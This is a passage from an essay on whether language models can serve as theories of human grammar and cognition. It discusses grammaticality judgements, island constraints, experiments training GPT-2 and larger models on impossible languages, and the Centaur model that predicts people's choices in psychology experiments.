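The best reply is to compare only sentences that mean nearly the same thing. "The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded" is improbable largely because nobody has any reason to say it. "The key to the cabinets were missing" and "The key to the cabinets was missing" convey the same message, so a difference in their probabilities mostly reflects grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) derives predictions from this reasoning and tests them on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. Differences in the models' probabilities within pairs correlated with people's preferences, but probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical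 sentences poorly when the sentences were unrelated.

Katzir is right that no probability threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But the choice between "are" and "destroys" was not a fair test, because the two words lead to different messages.

A network might also represent internally whether a sentence is grammatical, even though it outputs only probabilities. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a way to check, in which researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones using only the numbers inside the network. To make sure the probe isn't just detecting probability, they train it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied only on probability should then do no better than chance on new sentences.

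*Language Models Model Language* (2025) dismisses the whole objection for applying a criterion from a contestable theory of language. This seems too quick. Many adults with no training in linguistics can tell that Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, as *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) acknowledges while defending the models. That is an observation about people, and any theory of what speakers know should account for it. The same commentary reports that models with no fine-tuning appear unable to make such judgements explicitly, although their probabilities reflect grammar.

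The objection therefore shows that a language model yields no predictions about correctness until someone supplies a linking hypothesis, such as the rule that speakers accept the more probable sentence of a matched pair. The model becomes a theory of grammar, good or bad, only when it is combined with such a hypothesis. The objection doesn't prove that language models can't represent correctness.

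### Gaps and islands

The phrase "the man who Mary met yesterday and will talk to tomorrow" has gaps after "met" and "talk to", where a name would normally go. English speakers reject "the man who Mary met yesterday and will talk to you tomorrow", which has a gap only after "met". The linguist John Ross described this restriction in 1967. Linguists call phrases that block such gaps "islands".

Katzir reports that he, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla tested four language models on examples of this kind in 2022, and that none had learned the restriction. He infers that the relevant sentences are too rare in ordinary text for an unbiased learner to pick up the restriction, and that children, who learn it anyway, must have a suitable bias that the models lack.

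Piantadosi makes three replies. First, he notes that other studies have found that GPT models do well on various islands, which is a fair point against treating one failure as typical. Second, he argues that failures on single sentences are only anecdotes until generative linguists test a grammar of their own on the same material. But a wrong prediction counts against a theory even if no rival has been tested, though the lack of a better rival is a reason not to abandon the theory. Third, he says that closely related designs may soon get these sentences right. He is then claiming only that some network will match people, which no failure can refute.

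The models of 2026 are far stronger than those four and may well have learned the restriction. But if they learned it by reading more text, that would not help explain how children learn it from much less. The result makes the four models poor theories of English speakers. Their designs are poor theories of learning only if models built on them need more language than a child gets. Piantadosi thinks a child's amount may be enough for syntax, citing evidence that models trained on 10 to 100 million words already learn most grammatical features and that further training mainly teaches them about the world.

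Fox and Katzir added further judgements in 2024, and Katzir's lecture gives examples. "Talk to Kim, John will" is acceptable, but "Talk to, John will Kim" is not, because only words that form a unit, or constituent, can move together. "Kim spoke to every student who ever smoked" is also acceptable, but not if "some" replaces "every". Müller replies that some theories of grammar use links between individual words rather than constituents, and that researchers have found such links represented inside language models. This answers a demand that every theory should contain constituents, but a model must still judge the sentences correctly. Piantadosi cites a study that found significant knowledge of words like "ever" in an earlier language model, though the results depended heavily on how the researchers tested for it.

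### Patterns that the world's languages share

According to Katzir, no known language reverses the English restriction by allowing a gap in one half of such a phrase but not in both. Nor does any known language have a word like "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" would mean that there are more boys than smokers. We can check whether every boy smokes by looking only at the boys, but to check whether gleeb boys smoke, we would also have to count the girls who smoke. The meaning is easy to grasp, since "outnumber" expresses it, but words like "every", "some" and "most" never seem to work that way. Katzir argues that language models have no bias that would lead to these patterns, and Chomsky has long made the stronger claim that they can learn languages that no human could.

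Piantadosi replies that linguists have often announced universals and then found exceptions, and that the remaining ones may come from memory, communication or general learning rather than an innate grammar. For example, Katzir notes that no language has a sound pattern that requires words to read the same backwards. But children can learn mirror-image sequences in experiments, so this pattern can't be impossible for them to acquire, though it may be hard to remember. Piantadosi adds that establishing a universal statistically would take about 500 unrelated languages, probably more than exist. This is a reason for caution about whether the universals are true, but they are still scientific claims, because one well-documented exception would refute a universal such as Katzir's.

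The reply weakens the case for innate grammar, but it doesn't strengthen the case for language models as theories. None of the alternative explanations comes from a language model, and a network trained on English implies nothing about which words Swahili could have. That omission would be acceptable in an account of English speakers, but it is a large one in a theory of human language, which is what Piantadosi claims to have found.

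Katzir connects the omission to a general fault in how the models learn. On his view, a good scientist, and presumably a child, looks for the hypothesis H that minimises

length of H + length of the data D when described using H.

Language models are trained to reduce only the second term, so their training objective does not reward a short rule. Consider the strings aabbbccddd, abbcdd and abcd. People can see that each has as many c's as a's and as many d's as b's, but Katzir says that ChatGPT failed at puzzles of this kind. When he and his colleagues trained small networks to minimise both terms, the networks perfectly solved patterns that ordinarily trained networks had missed. Ordinary training also tends towards simple solutions, though, so it is a little too strong to say that it gives models no preference for short rules. The better learners were neural networks too, so the result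 counts against a training method and leaves open whether some other network could be a good theory.

### What generative grammar forbids

Piantadosi accuses generative linguists of protecting their theory from refutation. They used to argue that grammar must be innate because nobody could learn it from examples. Now that language models have learned a great deal of grammar, some of the same linguists object that the models learn too much, including languages that no human could learn. Others have also treated children's slowness in learning common constructions as evidence for innateness, and Piantadosi complains that nobody says what timing would be evidence against it.

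This criticism resembles Popper's complaint about Adler, but it is only partly fair. A learner with the right innate bias should pick up the patterns found in human languages from few examples and struggle with other patterns. These predictions are compatible, and an experiment could contradict either. The argument from slow learning is harder to defend. If both fast and slow learning support innateness, the speed of learning can't be evidence for it unless the theory specifies in advance which constructions should be learned late.

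Particular generative theories have forbidden many outcomes. Müller, who thinks most of these theories are wrong, says that linguists knew how to falsify them and did. One early idea, that speakers derive some sentences from others in a series of steps, implied that sentences with more steps should be harder to process. By 1974, experiments had shown that they were not. Another idea was subjacency, a supposedly universal limit on how far a phrase can move in one step. But linguists let languages differ in which kinds of phrase counted as boundaries, so a language that seemed to break the limit might only have different boundaries.

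Popper would have allowed that change if it exposed the theory to new tests, and at first it did. Each setting, or parameter, was supposed to control many features of a language at once, so a language with one of those features should have the others. Müller reports that none of the proposed correlations held up, and that linguists found violations of subjacency in Dutch, German and English.

The main part of universal grammar that survived after 2002 was "merge", the operation of combining two pieces of language into one. Müller calls it almost a triviality. Any language with phrases fits it, so it rules out far less than the parameters did. In Lakatos's terms, a programme is degenerating when its supporters respond to failures by claiming less, even though its earlier versions were good science.

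Linguists also made one bolder claim, that all human languages have recursion, meaning that speakers can put a phrase inside another of the same kind without limit, as in "Kim claims that Lee thinks that it will snow". Daniel Everett argued in 2005 that Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, has no recursion. A defender of the claim can answer that Pirahã speakers have the capacity but don't use it. This answer is testable, because it implies that Pirahã children could learn a recursive language as easily as other children.

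The distinction between competence and performance can also protect a grammar from contrary evidence. Katzir says that the rules of syntax are never sensitive to probability, which is a real prohibition. Yet studies of Goldberg's account have found that people rate a verb as worse in one construction the more often it appears in the competing one. A generative linguist can say that the ratings reflect performance rather than the grammar. It was reasonable to blame memory for the difficulty of the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog, because that explanation predicted that extra time would help. Blaming performance for the ratings would need a similar prediction, for instance that the effect of frequency disappears when people have longer to think. Millière notes that critics have used the same distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistics.

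Some generative linguists accept part of the criticism. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, calls Piantadosi's attack ruthless but writes that "generative linguists deserve it". He wants them to state their theories precisely enough to test them on the same data as language models. Ramchand (2025) objects that Chesi never directly defines the "generative grammar" whose end he is considering. The failure of a specific principle such as subjacency does not refute the broader idea that speakers have a mental grammar. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, doubts that rigour is the problem and blames the field's limited social ambitions. That might explain why the field has lost influence, but it has no bearing on whether its theories are true.

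### Whether being implemented makes up for forbidding less

A language model can forbid more outcomes than a grammar does. A grammar that marks "Someone laughed the man" as ungrammatical predicts only that people will dislike the sentence. A fixed network, with a fixed rule for turning its outputs into ratings, predicts how much they will dislike it, and can do the same for any other verb. The grammar's supporters therefore have more room to decide what it implied after seeing the results.

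An implemented network makes definite predictions, and large-scale testing exposes it to thousands of possible failures. This is an advantage over a theory that exists only in prose, but it doesn't help if the network's supporters can replace it after each failure, because then the successes belong only to whichever network happened to pass. Generative linguists have also revised their principles after failures, but they usually had to say which principle they were giving up. When GPT-2 fails a test and a later model passes, often nobody can say what claim about people has changed.

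Piantadosi did make one prediction: "with small architectural tweaks", networks will be able to learn from as little language as children get. This is hard to refute, because after any failure someone can try another tweak. The prediction would rule out much more if he named the design and the amount of text in advance, and predicted, say, that after 100 million words the network would prefer "the man who Mary met yesterday and will talk to tomorrow" to the ungrammatical "the man who Mary met yesterday and will talk to you tomorrow".

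## The test from languages that people cannot learn

Linguists who complain that language models learn too much usually rely on an argument best known from *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023). They hold that children are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn, but that ChatGPT and similar programs "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is an invented one with rules that, as far as linguists can tell, nobody could acquire as a native language. A typical example would make any sentence negative by putting "no" after its third word, whatever that word is.

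According to this argument, people can learn only certain languages, and a theory of human language has to explain this limit. Language models learn the languages people can't learn as well as the ones they can. The argument concludes that models and children learn English by different means, so the models explain nothing about people.

The middle step is a claim about how certain programs behave, so experiments can check it. Chomsky and colleagues linked to only one such experiment. Several more have followed, and their results conflict.

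### A theory that forbids and a learner that fails

Chomsky and colleagues extend the argument from languages to explanations, objecting that machine learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. As Yang, Aoyama and colleagues note in *Anything Goes?* (2025), Chomsky once compared language models to a physicist who announces a two-word theory, "Anything goes". That theory allows every law of nature, known or unknown, along with everything impossible.

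This is Popper's complaint about theories that forbid nothing, but a theory can forbid outcomes even when the learner it describes can learn anything. A tape recorder can repeat a list of digits of any length, yet the first adult who fails on a list of fifteen digits refutes the claim that human memory works like a tape recorder. Similarly, if some network learned every language equally easily, the claim that children learn as it does would imply that they could pick up backwards English as easily as English. That bold prediction is almost certainly false, so the claim would be a bad theory of children, but still a testable one.

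A theory can also describe a limited learner without forbidding much. The claim that children are born with some limit on the languages they can learn forbids almost nothing until someone says what the limit is.

The two ideas are connected when linguists ask why certain rules never appear in the world's languages. An account based on a learner that found all rules equally easy could not explain this, so the explanation would have to come from something else, such as the needs of communication or the history of the languages.

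### Shuffled, reversed and counted English

Chomsky and colleagues linked to a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. They trained recurrent networks, an older family that includes LSTMs, on unnatural text, including partly reversed sentences and sentences with randomised vocabularies. The networks still learned to match singular and plural verbs to their subjects with high accuracy. This supports the argument, but only for one ability and for a type of network that ChatGPT does not use.

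Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran a much broader test on GPT-2 small, a transformer with roughly 120 million weights. They took about 100 million words of English, meant to resemble what a child might hear, and altered every sentence by a rule. Here is "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." under three of the alterations.

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Even–odd shuffle | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
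| Full reversal | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Counting rule | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

The first two alterations move tokens rather than words. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf", for example, into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf". The even–odd shuffle takes every other token, then the ones it skipped. For the reversed version, Kallini and colleagues inserted a marker, R, at a random point and then reversed the whole sentence. In a milder version, they reversed only what came after R. The counting rule removes the verb's ending and puts a marker four words later, S for singular or P for plural.

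The control was ordinary English for the shuffles, English with R inserted for the reversals, and English with S or P directly after the verb for the counting rules. Kallini and colleagues trained five networks on each version, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training text. At intervals during training, they measured perplexity on 10,000 held-out sentences altered by the same rule.

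The control had the lowest perplexity in every group, but the gap varied a lot. Perplexity was highest for the version that put each sentence in a fresh random order, followed by versions with a fixed order for each sentence length, so that all nine-token sentences followed one pattern and all ten-token sentences another. Shuffling within small windows raised perplexity less, and the effect shrank as the windows got smaller. The reversed versions were close to their control, and the counting versions were even closer to theirs.

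The result for random order tells us nothing about GPT-2 in particular. Nine different tokens can appear in 9! = 362,880 orders. Even a predictor that knew in advance which nine were coming could not average a perplexity below

(9!)^(1/9) ≈ 4.1

on their random order, and neither could a child. The other alterations are reversible. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the English sentence, so a perfect predictor would score exactly the same on both versions. If a real network scores worse on the altered one, the network is responsible.

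Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, point out that a language with a different fixed scrambling of word order for every sentence length is in effect many languages at once. Almost any learner would find that harder than one language, so the network's large gap on it is weak evidence of a human-like bias. The languages with reversals and counting rules are a better test, and the gaps on those were small.

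Kallini and colleagues therefore examined the counting rules more closely by measuring each network's surprisal at the marker, S or P. The networks predicted the marker best when it came directly after the verb, worse when it came four tokens later, and usually worse still when it came four words later. That they usually did better with tokens than with words is a reason for caution in comparing them with people, because GPT-2 processes language in tokens and human speakers do not.

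To see how the networks handled agreement, they also ran a network on two sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, copied the numbers at one position and layer from one run into the other, and checked whether the predicted marker flipped. In all three kinds of network, the information stayed at the subject through about the third layer, then moved to the last position before the marker. The control networks learned to do this sooner, after about 1,500 training steps.

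Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is biased towards information locality, meaning it learns best when words that help predict each other are close together. Human languages tend to have this property, perhaps because people also process sentences one word at a time. The bias would explain why shuffling within small windows impaired learning less than shuffling within large ones.

Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the most significant comparison in the counting experiment contains a confound, a second difference that could explain the result. The definitions of the languages support this objection. Linguists call counting rules impossible because human grammar works with constituents, such as the phrase "his very messy bookshelf". But the control rule, "put the marker directly after the verb", does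 not mention constituents either. It differs from the counting rule in distance, since the counting rule puts the marker four words further on. A bias towards nearby words would therefore make the control rule easier to learn, whether or not the network was sensitive to phrases.

A fairer comparison would use a rule such as "put the marker after the object". This rule produces "He clean his bookshelf S every Sunday", while the four-word rule produces "He clean his bookshelf every Sunday S". The test sentences should have the same average distance between verb and marker under both rules. If the network still learned the object rule better, that would be evidence that it learns rules based on constituents more easily than rules based on counting.

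### Other languages and unusual word orders

Kallini and colleagues altered only English. Yang and colleagues tested 12 languages from four families, training GPT-2 small three times on each version. To keep the content the same, they used sentences already translated into all 12 languages, about 10 million words in English. They first repeated the English experiments at this smaller scale and got the same ranking of difficulty.

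Within each language, the real version almost always had a lower perplexity than its shuffled and reversed versions. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens in pairs gave a very slightly lower perplexity, a difference small enough to be chance. The pattern did not always hold across languages, since Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexities than English shuffled in windows of three tokens. A simple classifier given only the perplexities separated real languages from impossible ones with a score of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

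Yang and colleagues then tested word orders that no known language uses, though nobody considers them unlearnable. Languages differ in how they arrange a determiner (such as "the"), a number, an adjective and a noun, but linguists have found only some of the 24 possible orders. One of the missing orders would give "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot". If networks shared people's preferences, these orders should have been harder for them to learn.

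In English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese, all five rearranged versions were easier for GPT-2 than the original language, including the two with orders that no language has. Even English rearranged into its own usual order was easier than English, probably because real languages allow exceptions to their usual order, as in "a beautiful five days", and the rearranged versions had none. When Yang and colleagues put the words of each phrase in random order instead, perplexity rose again. GPT-2's performance seems to depend on whether phrases stay together and follow a fixed pattern, but not on which pattern they follow.

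In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) tested languages closer to the boundary between what people can and cannot learn. English generally puts a verb before its object and a preposition before its noun, and Japanese does the opposite in both cases. Most languages follow one of these two patterns. Xu and colleagues trained models on realistic versions of English and Japanese that broke such tendencies. The models learned the implausible versions more slowly but eventually did about as well on some measures. Bowers and Mitchell quote a caveat from an earlier version of the study that errors in altering the text might account for some or all of the difference. Such errors would make any altered language less regular, and so harder for every learner.

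### Nine languages and the opposite result

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2026), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, used the same method and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained GPT-2 models on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They altered each language in six ways, giving 54 comparisons between a real language and an impossible one.

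In most of the 54 comparisons, the two learning curves almost coincided. The real language had the lower average perplexity in 28, about what chance would give. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages. But in seven of the nine, the networks did no better on the real language than on its full reversal, and the same was true when only the first and third words of each sentence were swapped.

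Ziv and colleagues also asked whether the networks separated real languages as a group from impossible ones. Scores varied much more between languages than between a language and its impossible versions. For example, Russian and Italian were harder for the networks than every altered version of the other seven languages.

This second test is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that a network's perplexity is 20 on English, 25 on altered English, 40 on Russian and 50 on altered Russian. The alteration raises perplexity by 25% in both languages, so the network consistently predicts the real versions better, but perplexity differs more between the two real languages than between either one and its altered version. Perplexities on different texts are also not strictly comparable, and Ziv and colleagues, unlike Yang and colleagues, did not use translations of the same sentences.

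The 54 direct comparisons are more serious evidence, but counting them gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. Swapping two words leaves most of a long sentence intact, so it's unsurprising that either version could turn out easier to learn. Ziv and colleagues also seem to have trained each network only once. They report about an hour per run and 81 hours in total, which matches one run for each of the six altered versions and three controls in nine languages.

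It is unclear why the results differ so much. Ziv and colleagues list several technical differences from the earlier studies. They split text at spaces into whole words, while the earlier studies used tokenizers that can cut words into pieces. They also used different amounts of text and left out the usual warm-up, in which the changes to the weights start small. Their networks may have relied mostly on how common each word is, in which case they would score about the same whatever order the words came in. Testing the networks on agreement in ordinary sentences would show whether this happened.

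Ziv and colleagues admit that their choices could have changed the results, but argue that a link between learning curves and human learning should not depend on such choices. This is a fair criticism of treating GPT-2's learning curves as a theory of how children learn, but it applies equally to using the same curves as evidence against such a theory.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small learned reversed text far less well than natural text, with a final error score of 1.81 against 0.83. Kallini and colleagues had found only a small gap for reversal, and Ziv and colleagues usually found none. The new result comes from a single training run for each language, so it cannot settle the matter, but the disagreement among the three studies suggests that the result depends heavily on the details of training.

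### Judging sentences and producing them

All these studies measure how easy a language is by how well a network predicts it. That is a linking hypothesis, and perhaps not the best one. A language that people could learn fairly well might still die out because they could not speak it well enough to pass it on.

Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, separated these possibilities. They trained GPT-2-style networks on altered versions of English, then tested the networks' sensitivity to grammar and their ability to produce sentences. They measured sensitivity by checking whether a network assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a matched pair. Performance on these pairs declined only gradually as the alterations pulled related words further apart. Production was much worse, with the networks trained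 on impossible languages writing far fewer good sentences than the others once the sentences got longer.

This may be partly because errors accumulate when a network has to continue its own text. Janarthan and colleagues propose that impossible languages may be missing from the world because speakers would produce them badly, leaving the next generation with poor examples to learn from.

This proposal has the advantage of making a new prediction about people. Adults who learn an invented language with one of these rules should be reasonably good at telling right sentences from wrong ones, but should struggle to produce long sentences. If they produced long sentences as easily as they judged them, that would count against the proposal. The experiment with networks shows what to measure in people, but it cannot show which result they will produce.

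### Larger models

GPT-2 small was already old when these studies began and is tiny by current standards. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models of up to 14 billion weights from Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They conclude that large models master impossible languages, and side with Chomsky. The table gives some of their results as the percentage by which each model's perplexity was higher on the altered language than on the control.

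| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal after the marker R | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Even–odd shuffle | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Fixed order for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Random order | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

In the largest model, the gap nearly disappears for reversal and counting but not for the shuffles, so "master" is too strong. It is also unclear whether size closed the gap. Within the Qwen family, the gap for fixed orders was 21.8% with half a billion weights and 22.5% with 7 billion, and it fell only in the 14-billion model. The differences between columns may be due as much to model family as to size.

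The largest Qwen model reportedly scored 3.44 on randomly ordered sentences, which is too low unless the sentences were very short. The lowest possible average for nine different tokens in random order is 4.1, and the limit is higher for longer sentences. If the sentences weren't very short, the scores probably include something easy to predict, such as the filler tokens that programs add to make texts equal in length, and this would make all the gaps look smaller than they are.

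A more basic problem is that Jia and colleagues did not train the large models from scratch. They took models already trained on 9 or 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text and fine-tuned them on about 10 million words of an altered language. The models could already process English and had to learn only how the new version rearranged it, somewhat as an English-speaking adult might learn a code that reverses every sentence. Jia and colleagues think larger models succeed because they rely more on meaning and less on grammar, but the earlier training on English would also explain much of the result.

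So the test has shown little yet about how a large network would learn an impossible language as its first language. Finding out would mean training one large model only on altered text, perhaps trillions of tokens of it, and another on ordinary text for comparison. Even with GPT-2 small, Kallini and colleagues used only one design because of the cost.

### Whether some failures are guaranteed

Bowers and Mitchell believe that existing results already refute language models as models of human language learning. In their view, if a network easily learns a language that people cannot, the claim that it learns as people do is false. They think a network's difficulty with such a language shows nothing, because every learner must do badly on something, according to the "no free lunch" theorems.

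Suppose a learner sees the symbols 0, 1, 0, 1 and predicts that the next one will be 0, continuing the alternation. If we count every possible sequence equally, half of those that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so the learner will be right half the time. The same is true of a learner with any other rule. Doing better than chance on sequences with a certain pattern therefore means doing worse than chance on others.

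It follows that GPT-2 must do badly on some data, but the theorems don't determine which data. They don't imply that English will be easier than even–odd English, and a learner with different preferences could find English harder. Kallini and colleagues predicted the direction of the difference before they ran the experiment, and the results could have proved them wrong. The theorems are a reason not to be impressed merely because a network failed at *something*, such as sentences in random order, but they are no reason to dismiss a pattern of failures that matches the boundary of human language.

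The theorems are a bigger problem for Chomsky and colleagues, who wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "by design, unlimited in what they can 'learn' (which is to say, memorize)". Large networks can memorise almost anything, including random labels. But no learner can predict new cases equally well for every possible pattern, so a program with no bias towards some patterns over others could not have learned English. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) points out that impossible languages test whether a model shares people's inabilities, while most tests check whether it can do what people can.

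Both kinds of result can therefore reasonably be treated as evidence about whether a network learns like a child. If children could not learn fully reversed English, a network that learns it without trouble counts against the claim that it learns as they do. Trouble with a simple, regular but unnatural rule counts somewhat in favour of that claim.

### Whether people fail the test

Bowers and Mitchell wrote that Kallini and colleagues found two impossible languages harder to learn than English and the others almost as easy. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on that study, reply that *every* altered version of English was harder. Both descriptions fit the results, because the gaps were consistent but mostly small. Futrell and Mahowald think we should expect this pattern from a learner with soft preferences and no hard limits, and that such preferences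 may be all that learning a language requires.

Futrell and Mahowald also question whether people are limited in the way the argument assumes. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught adults real Italian and an impossible version with rules that depended on counting words. Futrell and Mahowald report that the participants learned the impossible version about as accurately and as fast as the real one.

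Critics of language models cite the same study for a different finding. *Large language models are not about natural language*, which Moro co-wrote, reports that rules based on counting words and rules based on phrases had different effects on a brain network that includes Broca's area, a region involved in language. On this view, the participants learned the impossible rules as they might solve a puzzle, without using the system that handles language. *Syntax Acquisition in Healthy Adults and Post-Stroke Individuals* adds that a "language savant", a person with an exceptional gift for languages despite cognitive impairments, could not learn such rules, although healthy adults can.

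This is a sensible defence, but it changes the claim. The claim is now that people can learn impossible languages, but not in the way that they learn natural ones. Equal accuracy on both kinds of language therefore does not show that a learner is unlike us, because the adults in the study also achieved it. The question for a language model is then whether it handles natural and unnatural rules by different internal means.

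The best evidence on this question comes from an experiment in which Kallini and colleagues copied GPT-2's internal values from one sentence to another, and it favours the critics. GPT-2 used the same internal steps for agreement whether the marker came directly after the verb or four words later. If people use different systems for the two rules, GPT-2 differs from them in the way that matters to the critics. The evidence is only suggestive, because a brain region is hard to compare with a network layer and neither of GPT-2's rules depended on phrases.

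The evidence about children is limited because nobody can raise a child on reversed English to test whether the child learns it. Linguists look instead at which languages exist and which rules children do and do not adopt, and infer that children could not learn reversed English. The inference may well be right, especially for the stranger alterations, but rules can be absent for other reasons, including the one Janarthan and colleagues propose, that the language would be difficult to speak fluently.

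### Unfalsifiable or falsified

Critics of language models often object both that the models are compatible with any result, as in Chomsky's comparison with "Anything goes", and that experiments with impossible languages have shown the models to be wrong about people. Both objections can be fair, but not to the same claim. If experiments with reversed sentences have contradicted a claim, then that claim was not compatible with every possible result.

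The first objection applies to the claim that some neural network, perhaps of a kind not yet built, learns language as children do. No result from GPT-2 on scrambled English could refute that claim.

The second applies to a claim such as "networks of GPT-2's design, trained on a child's amount of text, learn the same languages easily or with difficulty as children do". This claim forbids many outcomes, and the results on unusual word orders already count against it. The results on reversal would too, if Ziv and colleagues are right. But these results concern particular networks with particular training. Bowers and Mitchell's title refers to language models in general, which is a broader claim than experiments on a few designs can support.

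The second claim also depends on auxiliary assumptions. One is that a network's perplexity during training reflects how hard a language would be for a child to learn. Janarthan and colleagues instead measured the ability to produce long sentences, and found a much sharper difference between natural and impossible languages in similar networks. Anyone who declares the models falsified or vindicated should therefore say which measure they are assuming reflects difficulty for a child.

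Chomsky and colleagues rely mostly on the second objection. At its strongest, their argument is that language models are a false theory of how people learn. In making it, they accept that the models could have been a true theory. They support the argument with an experiment, which is relevant only if the models could have passed.

Defenders of the models face an equally awkward choice. If the results of Kallini and colleagues support the models, those of Ziv and colleagues must count against them. Futrell and Mahowald avoid this by saying that a model can be informative without being limited to possible languages. They prefer to ask which biases its successes and failures reveal. This is consistent with their view that language models do not replace linguistic theories, but it means they can no longer use the experiments to test the model as a whole.

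They still make a smaller, testable claim that a bias towards information locality helps both networks and people to learn language. If so, adults learning an invented language should find it harder the further its rules separate words that belong together, even when the rules are equally simple to state. For example, they should find the even–odd shuffle harder to learn than a rule that swaps neighbouring words in pairs. If they found the two equally hard, or found the swapping harder, that would count against the claim, regardless of GPT-2's results.

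## Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices

Psychologists have made a broader claim for language models, covering memory, learning and decisions as well as language. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They say this language model "can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They released it publicly, so other researchers could try it on their own experiments.

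### Turning Llama into Centaur

Binz and colleagues first rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, by hand. The resulting collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making. In a typical one, people repeatedly choose between two slot machines, which psychologists call "bandits", without knowing how often each one pays out. Others test memory, such as recall of lists of digits.

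Each transcript contains the instructions and then everything that one participant saw and did. In a gardening task, for example, people learn which trees grow well in which garden. One line records that the participant was shown a tree with leafiness 4 and branchiness 1 in the North garden, pressed J to reject it, and would have earned 50 points by planting it.

Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Binz and colleagues left all of these weights unchanged and added small sets of new ones, called adapters. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a table of weights W, the same layer in Centaur computes

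Y = XW + αXL₁L₂.

Training changes only L₁ and L₂, and α scales their contribution. If W is 8,192 × 8,192, it holds about 67 million weights. L₁ is then 8,192 × 8 and L₂ is 8 × 8,192, so together they hold about 131,000. Across the whole network, the adapters add roughly 105 million weights, an increase of 0.15%.

The training program scored only the participants' responses, so the adapters did not learn to predict the experimenters' instructions. It went through the data once, which took about five days on a single processor. When Binz and colleagues trained the model for longer, it overfitted.

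### Predicting new people and new tasks

In each experiment, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Before each response, Centaur received the instructions and the participant's record so far, then assigned a probability to every possible response. The score was −ln p, where p was the probability assigned to the participant's actual response, so lower scores are better. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to each of two options would give a score of 0.69.

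They compared Centaur with Llama without the fine-tuning, and with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics. One of these was a version of prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
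| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's response a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%. An earlier version of the same paper, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), groups the experiments into 40 types and gives a specialised model's score for 31 of them. Centaur beat the specialised models on 30 of these and narrowly lost on the other, a grammar test. The figure of 159 wins in 160 experiments, which some critics repeat, is therefore too high.

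The comparison also favoured Centaur because each model had to use one set of parameter values for everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit a specialised model to each person separately. Centaur could still adapt to individuals because its input included their earlier choices.

The other three tests are harder. One uses a new version of the familiar "two-step" task. In the usual version, participants choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a different planet, and then look for treasure where they land. Suppose a ship flies to the planet it rarely visits and the participant finds treasure there. Participants who simply repeat whatever choice led to treasure will pick the same ship again, while those who use their knowledge of the routes will pick the other ship, because it usually flies to that planet. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, which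 appear nowhere in Psych-101.

In the test with three slot machines, guessing would score about 1.10, so the specialised model's 0.98 is poor. Binz and colleagues had fitted that model to a task with two machines and applied it unchanged to the task with three. This is a strict test, close to the one Popov wants for theories of memory, and Centaur did much better on it. Binz and colleagues also kept every study of logical reasoning out of Centaur's training data. Centaur still predicted responses in those studies better than Llama did, though only modestly better than guessing. Binz and colleagues report good results on six more kinds of task, including moral decisions and economic games.

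### Response times and brain scans

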